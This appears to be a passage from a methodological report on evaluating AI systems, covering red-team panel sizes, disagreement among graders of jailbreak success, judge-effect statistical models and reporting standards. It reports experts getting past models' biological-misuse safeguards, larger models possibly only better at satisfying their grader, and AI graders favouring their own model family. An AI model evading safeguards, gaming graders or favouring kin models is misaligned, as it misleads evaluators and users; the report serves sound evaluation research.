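Suppose each novice has a 0.1% chance of breaking a system, each expert has a 20% chance of breaking the same system, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, for ten novices and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, for ten experts. An evaluator would need about 2,230 novices to match the ten experts.

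The table adds a mixed panel and assumes that everyone makes one attempt per hour.

| Panel | Average success rate | Best attacker's chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in the first hour | Average time to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten novices | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 100 hours |
| Nine novices and one expert | 2.1% | 20% | 21% | 4.8 hours |
| Ten experts | 20% | 20% | 89% | 1.1 hours |

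The average success rate can hide a dangerous attacker. Ten attackers with a 2.1% chance each would have the same average as the mixed panel, but each would be about a tenth as likely to succeed as the expert. The average also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

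The best attacker's success rate is more relevant to a company worried about one determined specialist. But it is easy to overestimate, because the best score in a group is partly luck. If ten equally skilled experts made five attempts each, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, there would be a 45% chance that at least one succeeded three or more times. An observer might then credit that person with a success rate of at least 60%. Evaluators can check whether the top scorers can repeat their results by giving them new tasks.

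Time to first success measures how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert work on one model and over seven hours on the other.

Each of these times comes from a single test, and the time to a first success varies a lot by chance. If successes arrived at random at a steady rate, the times for two equally secure models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison out of 20. The gap here is probably real, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop something new for the other. The 10 minutes therefore partly reflect what the expert already knew. The institute predicts that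 a novice would take far longer on the harder model, but it did not measure this.

Published times can also leave out people who failed. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, the median time from starting a first task to solving one was about 19 minutes among the 217 players who eventually solved something. Anyone who tried for hours and gave up without solving anything is missing from that figure. A fairer analysis would include such players and record that they had not succeeded after that many hours.

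Attackers' own records are another source of error. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants self-reported how long they had spent developing each attack. People may forget failed ideas, or disagree about whether reading and thinking count as work.

The panel calculation depends on the attackers succeeding or failing independently. Experts who have read the same research may try the same things. If they all succeeded or failed together, ten experts would have the same 20% chance of finding a failure as one expert, instead of 89%. A panel with varied backgrounds may therefore find more than a panel of equally skilled people who think alike.

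### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Some attacks have a clear outcome. Players in the HackerOne contest had to obtain a piece of hidden text, and the website could check automatically whether they had it. For most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. They also used an AI grader to judge whether the agent's reply concealed what had happened.

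It is harder to decide whether a piece of text is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. Agreement was low (κ = 0.32). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. The last increase suggests that attackers rated their own attacks somewhat differently from the reviewers.

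The choice of grader affected one of the study's main findings. The attackers' ratings showed no clear relation between a model's size and how hard it was to attack, while an AI grader's scores indicated that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. But Anthropic had trained those models to earn high scores from the same kind of grader, so the larger ones may have been safer or just better at satisfying the grader.

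AI graders also disagree with each other. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader.

| Grader | Success rate against Llama 2 | Success rate against Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
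| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama 3 was safer, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One who used only OpenAI Moderation could have concluded that it was less safe. Some of the disagreement came from OpenAI Moderation mistakenly flagging many of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs.

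All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator had marked as successes. Graders can therefore agree on most answers but disagree about most of the successful attacks.

The reported success rate also depends on the threshold for success. When one AI grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an attack succeeds if an AI grader gives the answer at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. Two red teams could do equally well but report different success rates because their rules differ.

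### When graders need specialist knowledge

Graders can disagree because they have different values, even when they understand an answer equally well. Mental-health experts disagreed about the safety of AI responses in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), which attributes this to their different clinical philosophies. It also cites the DICES dataset, in which raters' demographics predicted how they disagreed about safety. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found similar differences between demographic groups when raters judged images combined with text. Replacing lay graders with experts would not remove this kind of disagreement, and an average score would hide it.

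A grader may not know enough to tell whether a set of instructions would work. Ganguli and colleagues raised this problem because they did not know whether their crowdworkers understood weapons or chemistry well enough to judge answers about making bombs or methamphetamine. A lay grader could mistake confident nonsense for dangerous advice, or fail to notice that a technical answer was useful to a criminal.

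The human annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues, one of the researchers, had the same difficulty. The annotator could use programming experience to judge whether code would run, but might accept as plausible a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country's history or geography. Other people might judge differently, so Wan and colleagues treat these labels as a reference point, not the truth.

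One way around the problem is to ask only whether the model complied. Under the annotator's written rules, an answer to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. This makes grading easier for a non-specialist, but the success rate then measures how often the safeguards failed, not how much danger followed. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that its expert times don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

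Suppose a red team obtains 100 answers that look dangerous, and 30 of them are correct. A lay grader might count 100 successes, while a specialist counting only usable answers would report 30. Both figures are useful if readers know what each grader counted.

Even specialists can be wrong. When the institute tested how well models write laboratory instructions, it checked the scores by trying some of the instructions in a real laboratory. These trials give stronger evidence than any grader's verdict, but they are slow, and nobody could safely run them for the most dangerous requests.

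### What a failed red team shows

A red team's failure to find a weakness is evidence of safety only to the extent that the team would have found one if it existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be unbreakable or as weak as the one in the panel example. If ten novices fail to break it, the probability that it is weak falls only from 50% to 49.7%, which is almost no evidence of safety, whereas if ten experts fail, it falls to about 10%.

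Even the experts' failure leaves considerable doubt about how secure the system is. If each expert had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. Caution is also warranted because, by December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. When a less skilled or less persistent team fails, it may have stopped too early.

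Most users are not experts, so a company that wants to know what ordinary customers will encounter should test its product with people like them. Experts could mislead it by concentrating on attacks that customers would never attempt. But a panel of ten novices is too small to find rare failures reliably. If a million people each made one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, about 1,000 would succeed. A panel would need about 3,000 novices to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

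The panel's instructions should also match what the evaluation is meant to measure. Telling novices to attack the product tests what they can do on purpose. Most customers aren't trying to break it, so to find the problems they are likely to run into by accident, the panel should be told to use the product normally.

Novices' chances of success can also change quickly, because they don't have to discover an attack themselves. The institute's 10-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public. Once someone publishes a working method, people with little skill may be able to copy it, and an earlier novice panel's result would then understate the risk even if the model hasn't changed.

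## How can judge effects be separated from model effects?

Researchers can separate judge effects from model effects if they record who gave each verdict and have different judges evaluate some of the same outputs. A statistical model can then estimate how strict, skilled or unusual each judge is. Statistical analysis cannot separate the effects afterwards if each group of judges saw a different system, or if nobody measured the relevant kind of experience.

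### A trend without any change in the texts

Suppose a website asks visitors to judge the same set of articles every year. Skilled visitors identify 92.7% of the AI articles and the rest identify 56.7%, the rates that Russell and colleagues found for their two groups. In the first year, 10% of visitors are skilled, so the pooled rate is:

0.10 × 92.7% + 0.90 × 56.7% = 60.3%

A few years later, 40% are skilled:

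0.40 × 92.7% + 0.60 × 56.7% = 71.1%

The texts were the same and neither group had improved, but someone who saw only the pooled rates might conclude that AI writing had become easier to detect. The false positive rate would also fall from about 48% to 33%.

The trend disappears if the website reports the two groups separately. If it needs a single figure, it can use post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of a stated population instead of its share of the sample. In both years, the rate is 63.9% for a population in which 20% of people are skilled and 74.7% for one in which half are, so the figure means little unless readers know which population it describes.

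Post-stratification fails when the groups don't capture the relevant skill. Suppose the website asks only whether visitors often use chatbots, and 80% of skilled visitors and 40% of the others say yes. Weighting both years to an even split of frequent and infrequent users would give 60.6% in the first year and 70.3% in the later one. That removes only about a tenth of the false trend, because the share of skilled people rises in both groups.

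Small groups of judges cause a different problem. If a group makes up 30% of the population but includes only three of the judges, post-stratification gives those three people 30% of the influence over the result.

### Regression with judges and texts

A mixed-effects logistic regression can account for judges and texts at the same time. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 27% about −1. For a detection test, the model could be:

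log-odds(judge j calls text i AI) = μₘ + uⱼ + vᵢ + wⱼₘ

Here m is the source of the text, either a person or a particular language model, and μₘ is the average tendency to call texts from that source AI. The judge term uⱼ measures how readily judge j says "AI" about any text, and the text term vᵢ accounts for the peculiarities of text i. The last term, wⱼₘ, is a judge-by-model interaction, which lets judge j respond to source m differently from other judges.

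The input is a table with one row per verdict, listing the judge, the text and its source. The output is an average for each source and an estimate of how much judges and texts vary. Researchers can also add judges' LLM familiarity and its interaction with the source, to see how much of the variation between judges these account for.

The judge term measures a judge's leaning toward one verdict, much like the criterion c, while differences in skill show up in the interaction. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a simple version of this regression, with terms for the source, the judge and the poem but no interaction. The estimated chance of a "human" verdict was 54% for human poems and 52% for AI poems. The odds ratio was 1.08, with a margin of error from 0.69 to 1.71.

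The estimated variation between judges in that experiment was effectively zero, so they leaned towards "human" to about the same degree. They could still have differed in how well they told the poems apart. This regression could have produced the same result if half of them had recognised the AI poems and the other half had reversed the labels, as many of Farrell's translators did.

Another option is to model whether each verdict was correct, as in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The experiment randomly assigned people to see different kinds of AI-written explanation alongside 678 texts, half of them by humans. Its regression lets the effect of the explanations differ between human and AI texts, because a pilot suggested that some explanations favoured the answer "human". Such a bias raises accuracy on human texts and lowers it on AI texts,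 so an overall accuracy figure could hide it. The regression also includes the trial number to account for practice during the session.

Researchers can use a similar term to track judges from one session to the next. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students played a game in which they voted on which player was an AI. In a regression on 215 votes, with a term for each player, the baseline odds of a correct vote were about 1.5 times as high on the second day as on the first. The players had probably learned something, but the term for the day also includes the effect of anything else that differed between the sessions. A second group that started a day later would help separate learning from those other differences.

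### When judges differ only in strictness

Suppose a lenient judge gives chatbot A a score of 6 and chatbot B a 5, while a strict judge gives them 4 and 3. Both judges think A is better by one point. But if the strict judge had rated only A and the lenient judge only B, A would have scored 4 and B 5, so B would have appeared better.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, corrects for this by giving each judge a severity. It describes the choice between a score of k and the score just below it:

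log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here, θₙ is the quality of output n, δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i (such as accuracy or clarity), αⱼ is the severity of judge j, and the threshold τₖ is how hard it is to reach score k. If the other terms add up to 1, a judge with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance of giving the higher of the two scores, compared with 62% for a judge with a severity of 0.5.

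The inputs are the scores, together with who gave them and on which criterion. The outputs are a quality estimate for each answer and a severity for each judge. One severity is enough when judges differ only in strictness, because it cancels out when the same judge rates two answers:

(θ₁ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ) − (θ₂ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ) = θ₁ − θ₂

A single severity value can't describe a specialist who gives A a 4 and B a 5, because the specialist is two points harsher than the lenient judge on A but no harsher on B. The statistical model would need a judge-by-model interaction, or the researchers would have to report specialists separately.

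In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the log-odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality by about 1.3 among trained writers, but by only about 0.5 among general readers. A statistical model that accounted for general readers' greater liking for AI prose, but left out the interaction between judge group and fine-tuning, would give a single estimate of fine-tuning's effect that fit neither group.

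Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found similar interactions when they compared nine language models with human raters of online hate speech. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person, but their severity depended on the question. Relative to their overall severity, they were more likely to call a comment hate speech and generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what a single severity for each model would predict, far more than chance would produce.

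Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch approach to human ratings of article summaries, most of them written by language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria. The model T5 had the highest average score of the AI systems. After the Rasch adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked first and second, above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems, partly because some had harsher raters than others.

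This conclusion is doubtful, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. A harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by about the same amount, so differences in strictness should not have changed the ranking much.

The ranking may also have changed partly because of how the models were fitted. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate one for all the systems together. In a separate fit, low scores could mean either poor summaries or severe raters, and the estimates for different systems are comparable only if they are on a common scale. They present the analysis as a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way to find unusual raters than as a way to rank systems. For example, it identified one rater who mostly used the middle of the scale.

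A judge's severity can also change during a long evaluation, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends monitoring it. If judges become stricter but the statistical analysis treats their severity as constant, systems judged later will look worse than they are.

### Models for paired comparisons

Severity cancels out in a paired comparison, because a strict judge is strict about both answers. But judges can still differ in how carefully they choose and in what they prefer. The basic Bradley–Terry model ignores both differences:

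P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Here θ is each model's score, calculated from the votes. A vote from someone who read both answers closely counts the same as one from someone who clicked at random.

A single score per model can also fail to predict votes for reasons unrelated to who is voting. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such scores predict 1.8 million Arena votes. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Votes between related models were generally more lopsided than their scores predicted. This could be because voters differ or because similar answers are easier to compare, and the Arena data can't separate the two explanations. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

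Crowd versions of Bradley–Terry add a reliability for each judge. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that judge r makes an informed choice with probability qᵣ and otherwise flips a coin:

P(judge r picks i over j) = qᵣ × P(i beats j) + (1 − qᵣ) × ½

If careful judges prefer model i 80% of the time, a judge with a reliability of 0.5 will pick it 65% of the time. The input now includes each judge's identity, and the output includes each judge's reliability. Votes from unreliable judges then have less influence on the scores.

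Aczel and colleagues tested the method on ratings of compressed images, by repeatedly drawing random samples of the judges and checking whether the top-ranked system matched the winner of an official competition. With all the judges, their method picked the official winner 99.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a version without reliabilities. When they used only judges who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens, the figures were 99.9% and 98.9%. Screening had therefore solved most of the problem without the extra model. On votes from HUMAINE, Prolific's leaderboard, the gain was about one percentage point. (Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation.)

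A judge's reliability is hard to estimate from a few votes. An older crowd model did worse than the simple version on HUMAINE's data, and Aczel and colleagues attribute its weakness on the full set of image ratings to judges with fewer than 40 comparisons each. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), the original 2013 crowd model handles sparse data by adding imaginary comparisons to steady the estimates. Extra complexity doesn't always help, either. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li (2019) found that most methods for weighting workers did worse than a simple majority vote when each item had at least five labels and most workers were good.

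Hierarchical models allow groups of judges to have different preferences. For a judge in group g, the advantage of model i over model j becomes:

[θᵢ + u(i, g)] − [θⱼ + u(j, g)]

Here θ is a model's overall score and u is the group's adjustment to it. HUMAINE uses a version that also allows for ties and adds up separate adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics. It uses the votes and the voters' groups to produce an overall ranking and a ranking for each group.

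The statistical model pulls uncertain group estimates towards the average, a method called partial pooling. Suppose a group seems to like an AI model more than average by 0.5 log-odds, and true differences between groups typically have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the group has few votes and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, partial pooling reduces the estimate to 0.1. If the group has many votes and the standard error is 0.05, the estimate falls only to 0.4. This makes chance results in a small group less likely to be mistaken for a real preference, but it can also hide a real preference until enough people from that group have voted.

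Partial pooling can also work for individual judges. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives each clinician separate parameters when it combines their preferences, to reduce noise while preserving their disagreements.

A hierarchical model can adjust only for groups that the researchers recorded. In the model that Petrova and colleagues describe, an unknown characteristic contributes nothing to a voter's adjustment. They could add LLM familiarity in the same way as age, but only if they had asked participants about it. Because the model sums a separate adjustment for each characteristic, it would also miss a preference held only by people with a certain combination of characteristics, such as older people who use AI heavily.

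### Designing the evaluation

Statistical adjustment depends on different judges rating some of the same answers. Suppose a lay panel gives chatbot A an average score of 5.8 and an expert panel gives chatbot B 5.2. The difference could come from the chatbots or from the panels. If both panels also rate the same 50 answers, and the experts score them 0.8 points lower on average, B's adjusted score is 6.0, which is higher than A's 5.8. These 50 answers should come from both chatbots, because the experts might be harsher on A's answers than on B's.

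Shared items can also place new judges' ratings on an existing scale. Sachdeva and Boudol compared language models with human raters on 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores at the values from the human ratings, then estimated how severely the models rated. An evaluator could estimate the severity of each year's human judges in the same way.

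To measure change over time, researchers can keep a fixed set of text pairs and show them to a comparable sample of people every few months. If the verdicts change, the texts can't be the reason. Recruiting new participants each time is better, since returning ones may remember the pairs. Researchers should also keep the pairs secret. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that exposure changes what test scores mean, which is why secure testing programmes don't publish the questions they are using.

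Researchers can measure judges' skill directly with calibration items, which have known answers, instead of relying on what judges say about their experience. In a detection test, these can be texts of known origin. In a preference test, they can be pairs in which the researchers have added a factual error to one of the answers. The items have to test the relevant skill, since someone who catches a wrong date may still be poor at judging dialogue.

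An evaluation needs enough judges as well as enough items. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* gives an example from psychology in which differences between participants accounted for 29% of the variation in responses and differences between items for 6%. If judges and texts varied in the same proportions, the margin of error for an average score would be less than 40% as wide with 50 judges who each rated the same 30 texts as with five judges who each rated 300. Both designs would collect 1,500 verdicts.

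Comparing two models can require fewer judges if every judge rates both, because differences in strictness cancel out. But if judges rank the models differently, adding more texts can't make up for having only five judges.

None of these designs shows whether experience with AI causes better judgment, since heavy users may have been better readers to begin with. To test this, researchers could recruit people who rarely use language models and ask a randomly chosen half to edit AI drafts for a month. Both groups would then judge the same new texts.

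Some people would ignore the instructions. If 80% of the first group edited AI drafts but 30% of the comparison group did too, the difference would be only half the true effect. The researchers would need to record actual use and recruit more people. They should still compare the groups as assigned, because leaving out those who didn't comply would bring back self-selection.

Milička and colleagues randomly assigned whether judges received feedback on their guesses, which is one element of experience with AI, but analysed the groups with and without feedback in separate regressions. A single regression with an interaction between feedback and trial number would test directly whether feedback made judges improve faster.

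### When the majority is wrong

Crowd models usually have no answer key, so they estimate judges' reliability from agreement. In the image ratings that Aczel and colleagues analysed, judges' estimated reliability correlated with their agreement with the final ranking at 0.55 among screened judges and 0.72 among unscreened ones. This approach makes sense if the judges who disagree are careless, but it wrongly rates experts as less reliable when they disagree because they noticed something others missed.

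Suppose 80 lay judges prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 70% of comparisons, while 20 doctors prefer B in 80% because A makes dangerous errors. A plain average gives A 60% of the votes. With enough votes from each person, the best fit of Aczel and colleagues' crowd model would treat the doctors' votes as coin flips and raise A's estimated win rate to at least 70%.

If the lay judges had preferred A only 60% of the time, the best fit would instead favour B and treat the lay judges as the ones choosing at random, because the doctors would be much more consistent. The model would be right about the chatbots, but only because of how often people agreed, since it has no information about medicine.

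Some methods can fit the votes equally well with the whole ranking reversed. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply the gap between two models' scores by the judge's ability, and remove judges whose ability is negative. Flipping the sign of every score and every ability leaves the predictions unchanged, so they choose between the two solutions by assuming that most judges vote responsibly.

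The same ambiguity can arise when graders label red-team answers as harmful or harmless. The Dawid–Skene model estimates each grader's accuracy on harmful and harmless answers without an answer key. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to let some items be harder than others, but the extension needs an added constraint to rule out solutions in which the graders are systematically wrong.

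In *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019) tested what happens when a few experts are outnumbered. On 36 multiple-choice questions about medicine, the best of 45 workers was right 92% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 67% of the time. A method that estimated each worker's ability and each question's difficulty reached 69%. Kawase and colleagues then looked for a small group of workers who agreed with each other unusually often. The majority vote within that group was right 97% of the time.

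The method works when experts tend to agree and everyone else guesses at random. On a set of English questions, the same step lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 47% to 40%. The method could also fail badly if lay judges share a misconception, because they would agree with each other too. For example, the Finnish judges who thought a chatbot couldn't write casually might have looked like experts. Calibration items can prevent this because they test whether each judge is right, regardless of whether other judges agree.

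### When an average hides opposed groups

If half the judges prefer model A 80% of the time and the other half prefer model B 80% of the time, A's average win rate is 50%, the same as if no judge had a preference. Reporting the groups separately shows the disagreement, but a company may still have to choose which model to offer.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers choosing at random between several models instead of ranking them. A maximal lottery sets each model's probability so that the chosen model is expected to win at least half the votes against any rival. It doesn't need a single score for each model, so it still works if voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

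Their example has two groups of voters and three models. The table converts their figures to win rates.

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | 80% | 20% |

A maximal lottery can change sharply when the mix of voters changes, just as the pooled detection rate did. If 60% of the voters speak English, Model 1 beats both rivals in the pooled votes, with 56% against Model 3, so the lottery always picks Model 1, even though Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to it 80% of the time. If only 40% speak English, Model 1 loses to Model 3 and no model beats both others, so the lottery picks Models 1 and 3 about 45% of the time each and Model 2 about 9%.

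To reduce this problem, Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst-case win rate across all groups. In this example, the robust lottery picks Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 40% of votes against any rival in either group, while always picking Model 1 could win as little as 20%. When the researchers divided real Arena votes into four groups by language, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the robust one spread its choices over four models.

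An evaluator could divide judges by LLM familiarity or domain expertise instead of by language. But a robust lottery protects every group's preferences, including those based on mistakes. That is reasonable when readers have different tastes in fiction. In the example with the doctors, the lottery would give weight to the lay judges' preference for a chatbot whose dangerous errors they hadn't noticed.

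## What should an evaluation report say about its judges?

An evaluation report should make clear whose judgment its claim depends on and describe the judges well enough for readers to check that they were the right people. Two detailed reporting standards, one for evaluations of language systems and one for tests of dangerous capabilities, cover recruitment and domain expertise, but neither includes a question about how much the judges have used language models.

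### Start with the claim

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide what they are testing, and why, before they run a test (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). When people are the judges, that decision also determines whom to recruit.

To measure how often a chatbot fools the public, evaluators should use lay judges and report their average. To show that nobody can tell the chatbot from a person, they need the most skilled judges available. A company that claims its chatbot's medical answers are correct needs doctors to check them, because patients may approve of a wrong answer. How strongly a company can claim that its safeguards resist misuse depends on how skilled the attackers who tested them were.

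The relevant people to compare a model with aren't always experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, each report should state what type of attacker the developer is worried about, for example a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. If a report compared the model only with PhD biologists and the model scored lower, readers might conclude that it was safe, even though it could still know far more than that group.

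### Representative panels and expert panels

A representative panel's results apply directly to the people who will use the system. The International Network recommends that tests resemble real use as far as practical, and for a public chatbot that means testing with ordinary people's questions, knowledge and patience. A representative panel also avoids arguments about who counts as an expert, a term that McCaslin and colleagues say leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

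The case for experts is strongest when users can't check what a system tells them. People who ask a chatbot about a contract want a correct answer, but a panel of people like them can only say whether they find the answer convincing. Skilled judges can also catch faults that ordinary users may learn to notice later. But expert panels are often small, and people recruited through the same professional network may think alike. McCaslin and colleagues add that a simple majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent.

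When lay people will rely on answers they can't check, a report should give results from a lay panel and an expert panel that judged the same answers. Suppose ordinary users accept 85% of a legal chatbot's answers, and lawyers find 40% of its answers wrong. The most useful figure is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by users. It could be anywhere from 25% to 40%, given only those two totals. If both panels judged the same answers, the evaluator could count the ones that users accepted and lawyers found wrong.

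The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tried something similar in a pilot evaluation, combining expert annotators' judgments with the perceptions of the people who tested the systems in what NIST calls measurement trees. A combined score is useful only if readers can still see its parts, since a system that pleases users and one that satisfies experts could get the same total.

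### What the standards ask about judges

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form for recording how people evaluated a language system. It has questions on how many judges there were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and how many belonged to each subgroup. On this form, "expert" means a domain expert, such as a meteorologist assessing a weather-forecast generator. This definition made sense in 2021, when few people had used a language model.

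*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) updated the form but added no question about judges' familiarity with LLMs or their use of AI while judging. Researchers could mention either in a box for "other characteristics", but the form doesn't prompt them to. The section on statistical power covers the number of outputs, although having too few judges can be just as serious a problem.

The new version may also make it harder to see how researchers selected their judges. The 2021 recruitment question mentioned inclusion and exclusion criteria, but the new one doesn't. The instructions also tell researchers to count only the judges whose verdicts contributed to the results. A separate question covers quality checks, but a study like the one with GPT-4o articles could still list five expert readers without mentioning that the researchers had tried ten frequent users.

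McCaslin and colleagues' standard is more demanding about the people who grade a model's answers. For full credit, a report must state how many graders there were, their qualifications and affiliations, how they were recruited and any training they received. It must also state whether grading was blind, how many people graded each answer and how much they agreed.

Some tests also have a human baseline, the score people get on the same test as the model. For these, the report must give the time allowed, the time people spent, their incentives and the resources they could use. McCaslin and colleagues' advice on baselines repeatedly cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who criticise claims that a model is "above human average" when the report doesn't define the humans' level of expertise. Small samples make a baseline noisy, so evaluators should ideally calculate in advance how many participants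 they need.

McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording for a baseline rules out AI assistance, but they set no matching requirement for graders. Their standard also covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), so it doesn't apply to red teaming.

Recent official guidance concentrates on automated tests. The International Network's document leaves out red teaming and expert assessment, and NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, covers automated tests. But automated grading still depends on human judges when its scores are checked against human judgments, as the International Network recommends. If those judges can't recognise a wrong answer, they will approve a grader with the same weakness. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state how many people did this check and their qualifications.

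### What published reports leave out

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that, for 90% of tasks, papers on language technology described how the researchers recruited judges. The papers gave the judges' language proficiency for only 24% of tasks and released the judges' guidelines for 34%. The true rates may be lower, because the team found papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that discuss it prominently.

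A checklist alone may not improve reporting much. In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced one that covers human judges. Reporting had already been improving since 2018, and it took a modest step up in 2022 before progress slowed. Nobody knows what would have happened without the checklist, but the trend doesn't suggest a large effect.

Human baselines are often missing or poorly described. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that process both images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers gave a human baseline and 305 did not.

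AI companies' own reports are also uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against McCaslin and colleagues' standard. The three reports were among the most detailed available, and the companies had published them before the standard existed. For 16 of the standard's 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met any of the other seven.

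All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind left out the human scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini's results and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because on the virology test the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. The format can make a large difference, since o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one.

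None of the audits by Kunilovskaya, Reed and their colleagues or in *HumanVQA* recorded whether reports describe judges' experience with AI, so we don't know how often they do.

### When judges use AI

People paid to do research tasks themselves sometimes give the work to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave crowdworkers a summarising task and estimated, from their keystrokes and the wording of their summaries, that 33–46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half.

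These figures are three years old and come from writing tasks, which take more effort than choosing between two buttons, so they aren't estimates of how many judges use AI today. But they show that evaluators can't assume that asking people not to use AI will stop everyone. Blocking copy and paste is also a weak barrier now that chatbots can read a photo of a screen.

Judges who use AI can change a result even if they are a minority. Suppose readers can't tell AI articles from human ones, but 30% of them ask a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The panel's accuracy would be 62%, which would wrongly suggest that people can tell the difference. In a preference test, the effect could be harder to notice. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably.

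Written explanations used to be a reasonable check that judges had read the texts, but a chatbot can now write them. The AI-assisted summaries in the 2023 research were good but unusually similar. If judges' explanations were similar because the judges had used AI, a researcher might wrongly think they had independently noticed the same clues.

Evaluators don't always need to forbid AI. If the claim is about how often office workers would fall for a fake email, and those workers normally have a chatbot, the judges should have one too. Either way, the report should state what judges could use, how the evaluators enforced any limits, and how many judges admitted using AI when asked afterwards. Judges are more likely to admit it if their pay doesn't depend on the answer.

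### What to disclose

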